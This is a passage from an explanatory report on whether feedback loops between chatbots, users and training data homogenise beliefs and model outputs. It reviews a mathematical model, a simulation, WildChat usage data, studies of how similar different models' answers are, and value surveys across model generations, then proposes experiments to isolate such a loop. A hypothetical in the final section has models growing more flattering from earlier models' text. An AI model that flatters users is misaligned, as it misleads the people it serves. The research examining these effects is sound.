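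In the mathematical model, one AI system and N − 1 users try to estimate an unknown number. Each user makes noisy measurements and also considers the AI's estimate, which the AI forms partly from the users' estimates. The users treat the AI as an independent source, so when it repeats their own evidence to them, they count that evidence again. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each user's stated confidence, and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the AI's. One unit of the AI's confidence then passes to the users and comes back as:

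(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If this product is below 1, the echoes die away and everyone's estimate approaches the truth. If it is above 1, the echoes grow exponentially, early measurements count for far more than later ones, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough to push the product above 1. The product isn't necessarily above 1 for a chatbot with millions of users, because people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group.

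In the simulation, one hundred copies of GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, played people with opinions taken from the internet forum Reddit. Another copy played a trusted authority, which read all their opinions and sent back a summary. None of the copies was retrained. On each of four topics, such as whether a falling population is good for future generations, the group converged on a view near one end of the scale. This is weak evidence about human beliefs, because the prompts specified how much the simulated people should trust the authority, and a group made up of copies of one model may simply drift towards that model's default answer.

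The usage data comes from WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a single website over a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the diversity of ideas about morality, politics and religion in the users' messages. This diversity fell over the year in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5.

The researchers also looked for sudden changes when the website switched to a new version of a model. On their main measure, the trend in diversity turned downwards at all three switches they could test. They then followed the most active 1% of users, controlling for user identity and the passage of time. All six measures of diversity fell after updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant.

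A fall in the diversity of messages doesn't necessarily mean that people's beliefs changed, since they may only have started using the chatbot for different tasks. Qiu and colleagues call their results early-stage evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. The data also covers only the influence of models on users, so it can't show that users' narrower messages made the next model narrower.

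### Similar answers from different companies

Models from different companies might grow more alike if they learn from one another's text on the web. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a metaphor, to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They used another model to convert every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then scored how similar these lists were, where 1 means that two answers are practically identical.

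Different models' answers to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Models from DeepSeek and OpenAI both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when describing a phone case.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that this comparison is too easy, because any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic and a style. They found that pairs of answers expressing different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief", typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. The similarity that Jiang and colleagues found is therefore less remarkable than it looked, but their pairs of answers to the same request still scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with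 different ideas.

The models may also be no more uniform than people. In the newer study, 80.5% of answers from 15 models compared time to a river, but people have used that metaphor since ancient Greece. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but suspected that models had written most of what people sent in. Developers who pay for new human text to reduce the share of machine text in their data may also receive text that models wrote.

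The newer study included models released after the first, so the two allow a rough comparison over time. In the newer study, two answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805, about the same as in the 2025 study. The river metaphor was somewhat less common than the 90.2% that Schaeffer and colleagues found in answers from 43 of the original models. Models therefore showed no sign of becoming more uniform between the two studies, though the models and requests differed, and the studies were only about a year apart.

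Models from different companies could also be alike without any loop. They learn from much the same web pages, and preference training pushes them towards whatever similar groups of raters like. Jiang and colleagues mention contamination with synthetic data as another possible cause, but write that they can't identify the cause because companies keep their training details secret.

### Values across model generations

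*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct claim about successive releases, reporting that the values of GPT, Qwen and Llama models have become more concentrated from one generation to the next. Each of 106 models answered 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, in 625 invented situations. The researchers converted the answers into scores for ten values, such as security, tradition and achievement, and used the program UMAP to plot each model's scores as a cloud of points in two dimensions.

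In the plots, the clouds shrink from GPT-2 to GPT-5, and from early to late Qwen and Llama models. The trend is less clear in the numbers for individual models. In the table, "spread" is the size of an ellipse fitted to a model's cloud. The last column shows how far the model's average scores are from those of the people surveyed.

| Model | Spread | Distance from the human average |
|---|---|---|
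| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.099 | 1.079 |
| GPT-4o | 0.116 | 0.952 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.080 | 1.027 |
| GPT-5 | 0.150 | 0.974 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.210 | 0.696 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.169 | 0.750 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.083 | 0.909 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.079 | 0.764 |

The spread fell slightly between the two Qwen generations, but GPT-5 had a larger spread than any of the three earlier GPT models listed. Two Claude models from 2026 had the largest spreads in the same set of results, at 0.453 and 0.480. UMAP makes these spreads hard to compare, because it is designed to keep similar points close together and doesn't reliably preserve the size of a cloud of points.

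Even a steady fall in spread would only mean that a model answers more consistently from one situation to another. It could do that without holding any value more strongly, so the fall wouldn't be trait amplification. The distances from the human average don't grow steadily either. According to the paper, successive releases keep shifting a model's values rather than fixing them in place.

The scores are also open to doubt. Five language models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, classified each question by the values it measures. All five labeled a question about the importance of friends as measuring stimulation and conformity, although the theory behind the ten values has a separate category, benevolence, for concern about people close to you.

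Where concentration did increase, other causes could explain it. In the plots, models trained to follow instructions have tighter clouds than their pretrained versions, so deliberate training can concentrate answers within a single generation. Larger Qwen models also have tighter clouds than smaller ones of the same generation. GPT-2 is far smaller than GPT-5 and was not trained to follow instructions, so its answers may be scattered because it can barely answer survey questions. Each generation also learned from newer data. Zhang and colleagues attribute the concentration mainly to alignment training and to the way large models compress their data, not to a loop.

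### What would isolate a loop

Developers filter their training text, buy new human text and change how they want their models to behave. These choices can hide amplification, and can just as easily produce changes that look like it. Suppose text from earlier models makes a new model more flattering, but its developer also trains it to flatter less. The released model may flatter less than the last one, even though the loop is still amplifying flattery. A trait that stays constant across releases is therefore weak evidence that no loop exists.

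Companies rarely disclose what share of their training text is model-written. The most useful disclosure would include that share for each stage of training, which models wrote the text, how the company sampled and filtered it, and whether training continued from an earlier model's weights. Outsiders could then check whether traits grew most in the releases that learned most from earlier models.

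Machine text has spread unevenly across languages, which creates a natural experiment, because comparing languages within one model holds size, release date and developer constant. If machine text on the web amplifies a trait, the trait should grow fastest from release to release in the languages where that text has spread fastest. Alignment training could confound the result if developers do more of it in some languages than in others, so this comparison would also be more reliable if they disclosed how much they do in each.

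A developer could get a clearer answer by training two small models in the same way on a recent copy of the web. The developer would remove the pages that a detector flags as machine-written from one model's training data, and an equal number of unflagged pages on the same subjects from the other's. Any difference between the models beyond what chance produces would probably come from the machine-written text, though the detector would make some mistakes. Repeating this with a copy of the web from each year since 2022 would show whether the difference is growing.

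None of this would test the part of the loop that involves users' beliefs. Qiu and colleagues suggest that companies with their own chatbots should run randomized trials. A company could give a new version to a random half of its users and compare what the two halves write over the following months. It could then train two otherwise identical models, one on each half's messages, to see whether changes in the users' writing carry over into the next model.
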